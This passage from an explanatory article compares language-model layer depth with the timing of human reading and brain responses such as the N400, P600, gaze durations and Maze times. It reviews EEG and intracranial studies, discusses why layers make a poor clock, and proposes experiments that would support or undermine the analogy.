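| ZuCo, gaze duration | 38.10 | 38.13 | 35.59 | 29.82 | 15.94 |
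| ZuCo, N400 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 9.85 | 9.75 | 8.44 | 5.68 | 2.67 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.18 | 3.00 | 5.69 | 12.06 | 23.77 |
| Novels, gaze duration | 22.11 | 23.39 | 22.83 | 15.77 | 6.53 |
| Novels, N400 | 56.86 | 38.04 | 22.77 | 16.07 | 22.58 |
| Novels, N400 (tuned lens) | 11.31 | 6.12 | 16.19 | 29.49 | 37.11 |

In these texts, gaze durations and self-paced reading times fit the early layers best, and Maze times fit the last layers best. The ZuCo comparison is especially useful because its gaze durations and N400 came from the same people in the same session. Their gaze durations fit early layers and their N400 fit later ones, although the gains for the N400 were tiny.

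In a regression across all the datasets, covering 23,154 combinations of dataset, model, layer and lens, Kuribayashi and colleagues confirmed that the N400 and Maze times fit deeper layers than gaze durations and self-paced reading times do. The difference remained when they considered only words at the end of a sentence or clause, where researchers often measure the N400.

However, the depth of the layers that best fit the N400 varies with the dataset and the lens. With the tuned lens, the last fifth of the layers gave the best fit in four of the eight N400 datasets, the first fifth in one, and the layers between them in three. For the sentences from novels, changing the lens moved the best fit from the first fifth to the last. Intermediate layers can therefore fit the N400 better than the last layers, but they often don't.

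Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that the amount of context may explain the pattern. Surprisal from early layers resembles that of a simple model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. Surprisal from deeper layers increasingly resembles the output of the 66-billion-parameter OPT, which uses context well. Readers may move their eyes off a word before they have fully used the context, while the Maze task requires them to use it before choosing a word. Layer depth might then correspond to how much context a response uses, and only indirectly to how late the response occurs.

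The study included no P600 data, so it does not show whether the P600 fits deeper layers than the N400.

### Matching layers to milliseconds

The strongest evidence that deeper layers correspond to later brain activity comes from electrodes placed directly on the brain. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, they trained linear models to predict brain activity at every moment from two seconds before to two seconds after a word began. They then found when each layer's predictions were best.

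In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in both grammar and meaning, deeper layers best matched brain activity at later times. The correlation between layer number and the time of the best match was 0.85 for words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. It was 0.92 and 0.93 in two areas of the temporal lobe, but an area close to the auditory cortex showed no such pattern. Llama 2 gave similar results.

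The order could have a trivial cause if early layers mostly represented the previous word, late layers the current one, and middle layers a blend of the two. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues built 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers matched the brain's timing significantly better than the artificial ones.

Even so, the timing does not fit a sequence from N400 to P600. The times at which different layers best predicted brain activity were most spread out in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe. There, layer 1 predicted activity best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after it began. The layers would therefore cover only the period up to the peak of the N400, and none would match the P600. This comparison is rough, because the electrodes measured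 high-frequency activity in small areas of the brain, not ERPs at the scalp.

Scalp recordings give weaker support. In *Comparing LLM layerwise activation with EEG dynamics during language comprehension with RSA*, Brennan, Figueiredo and Mora (2024) compared the 12 layers of GPT-2 with EEG data from 33 people who had listened to a 12-minute audiobook. They made the comparison at 12 moments, up to one second after each word began. The similarity first became reliable at layer 6, increased up to layer 10 and then declined.

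Each of these layers matched the EEG from about 200 to more than 800 milliseconds, and later layers also resembled early brain activity. Similarity peaked at about 200 milliseconds in layers 6 and 7 and at about 500 in layer 10. But Brennan and colleagues call such peaks notoriously noisy, and they found little evidence overall that earlier layers match earlier responses.

A larger comparison, *Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2025), links the N400 with middle and high layers. It used the hidden states of 16 models to predict the EEG of English and Chinese readers. The match was usually best between layers 10 and 30, roughly the upper two-thirds of most of these models, which have about 30 layers.

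The link with the N400 is indirect. The predictions matched the recordings at central and frontal electrodes at about 400 milliseconds, but the researchers did not test which layers produced that match. Their scalp maps end at 500 milliseconds, when the P600 is only beginning.

The same study found that the EEG changed continuously during reading, whereas the models' hidden states changed gradually until a sudden jump near the last layer. The jump may have more to do with preparing the output than with understanding the sentence. Either way, equal steps through the layers would not correspond to equal steps in time.

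Which layers match the brain responses also depends on the model. *Large Language Models Encode Theory-of-Mind Individual Differences* (Lombardi, Battaglini and colleagues, 2026) used surprisal from each layer of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Minerva to predict the N400 to metaphors. The matching layers differed substantially between the models, although all three were similar in size.

### Why layers are a poor clock

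A model runs all its layers for every word, whether or not the sentence contains an error. By contrast, the P600 might reflect a repair process that starts only after the brain detects a problem.

The brain also has to process several words at once. In the axe experiment, a new word appeared every 500 milliseconds, so the next word was already on the screen during the P600 to "axe", which was measured between 600 and 800 milliseconds. A left-to-right model can also keep responding to "axe" while it processes the next word, but it starts that word at layer 1. The model's counterpart to the P600 could therefore be in the early layers of the next word, and a comparison of only the hidden states for "axe" would miss it.

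BERT and RoBERTa are also hard to compare with human readers because they process the whole sentence at once. In "The cats won't eating the food", "food" can affect the hidden state of "eating", but a reader who has just reached "eating" has not seen "food". The order in which anomalies appear across RoBERTa's layers therefore cannot represent the timing of word-by-word reading.

Neighbouring layers are also very similar, since each layer adds its changes to the hidden state it receives. If layer 20 matches a brain response, layer 21 probably will too. A correlation of 0.85 between depth and time is therefore less conclusive than it would be if the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL were independent observations, because they amount to far fewer. The comparison with blended layers reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because real layers can also change smoothly along a curved path.

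The N400 and P600 also overlap at the scalp. Aurnhammer and colleagues found a small negative voltage in the P600 window for unexpected words unrelated to the nearby clause, apparently left over from the N400. A layer that tracks only association could therefore correlate with the P600 window even if the P600 itself does not depend on association. This overlap might partly explain why both correlations in *LLMs Electrified* rose together.

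### Findings that would support or undermine the analogy

The best test would use stories that change one component without the other. When John leaves a restaurant and then opens the menu, the P600 increases but the N400 does not. When he enters an apartment and opens the menu, both increase. Researchers could give these stories to several left-to-right models and compare each layer with each moment of the EEG, after correcting for overlap.

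The analogy would gain support if the hidden states for "menu" distinguished the restaurant from the apartment in early layers, but leaving from entering only in deeper layers. The early layers should also explain something about the N400 that the deeper layers do not, and the deeper layers something about the P600 that the early layers do not. The same order would have to appear in models from different families.

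The analogy between layer depth and time would be weaker if the same layers matched both components best, or if the order changed from one model to another. Grammatical errors would be an even harder test. "The spoiled child throw the toys" produces a P600, so deep layers should match that response best. If early layers did instead, depth could not stand for time, at least for this kind of error. This outcome is plausible because probes already detect agreement errors well before the deepest layers, but none of the comparisons with brain recordings described here tested grammatical errors layer by layer.
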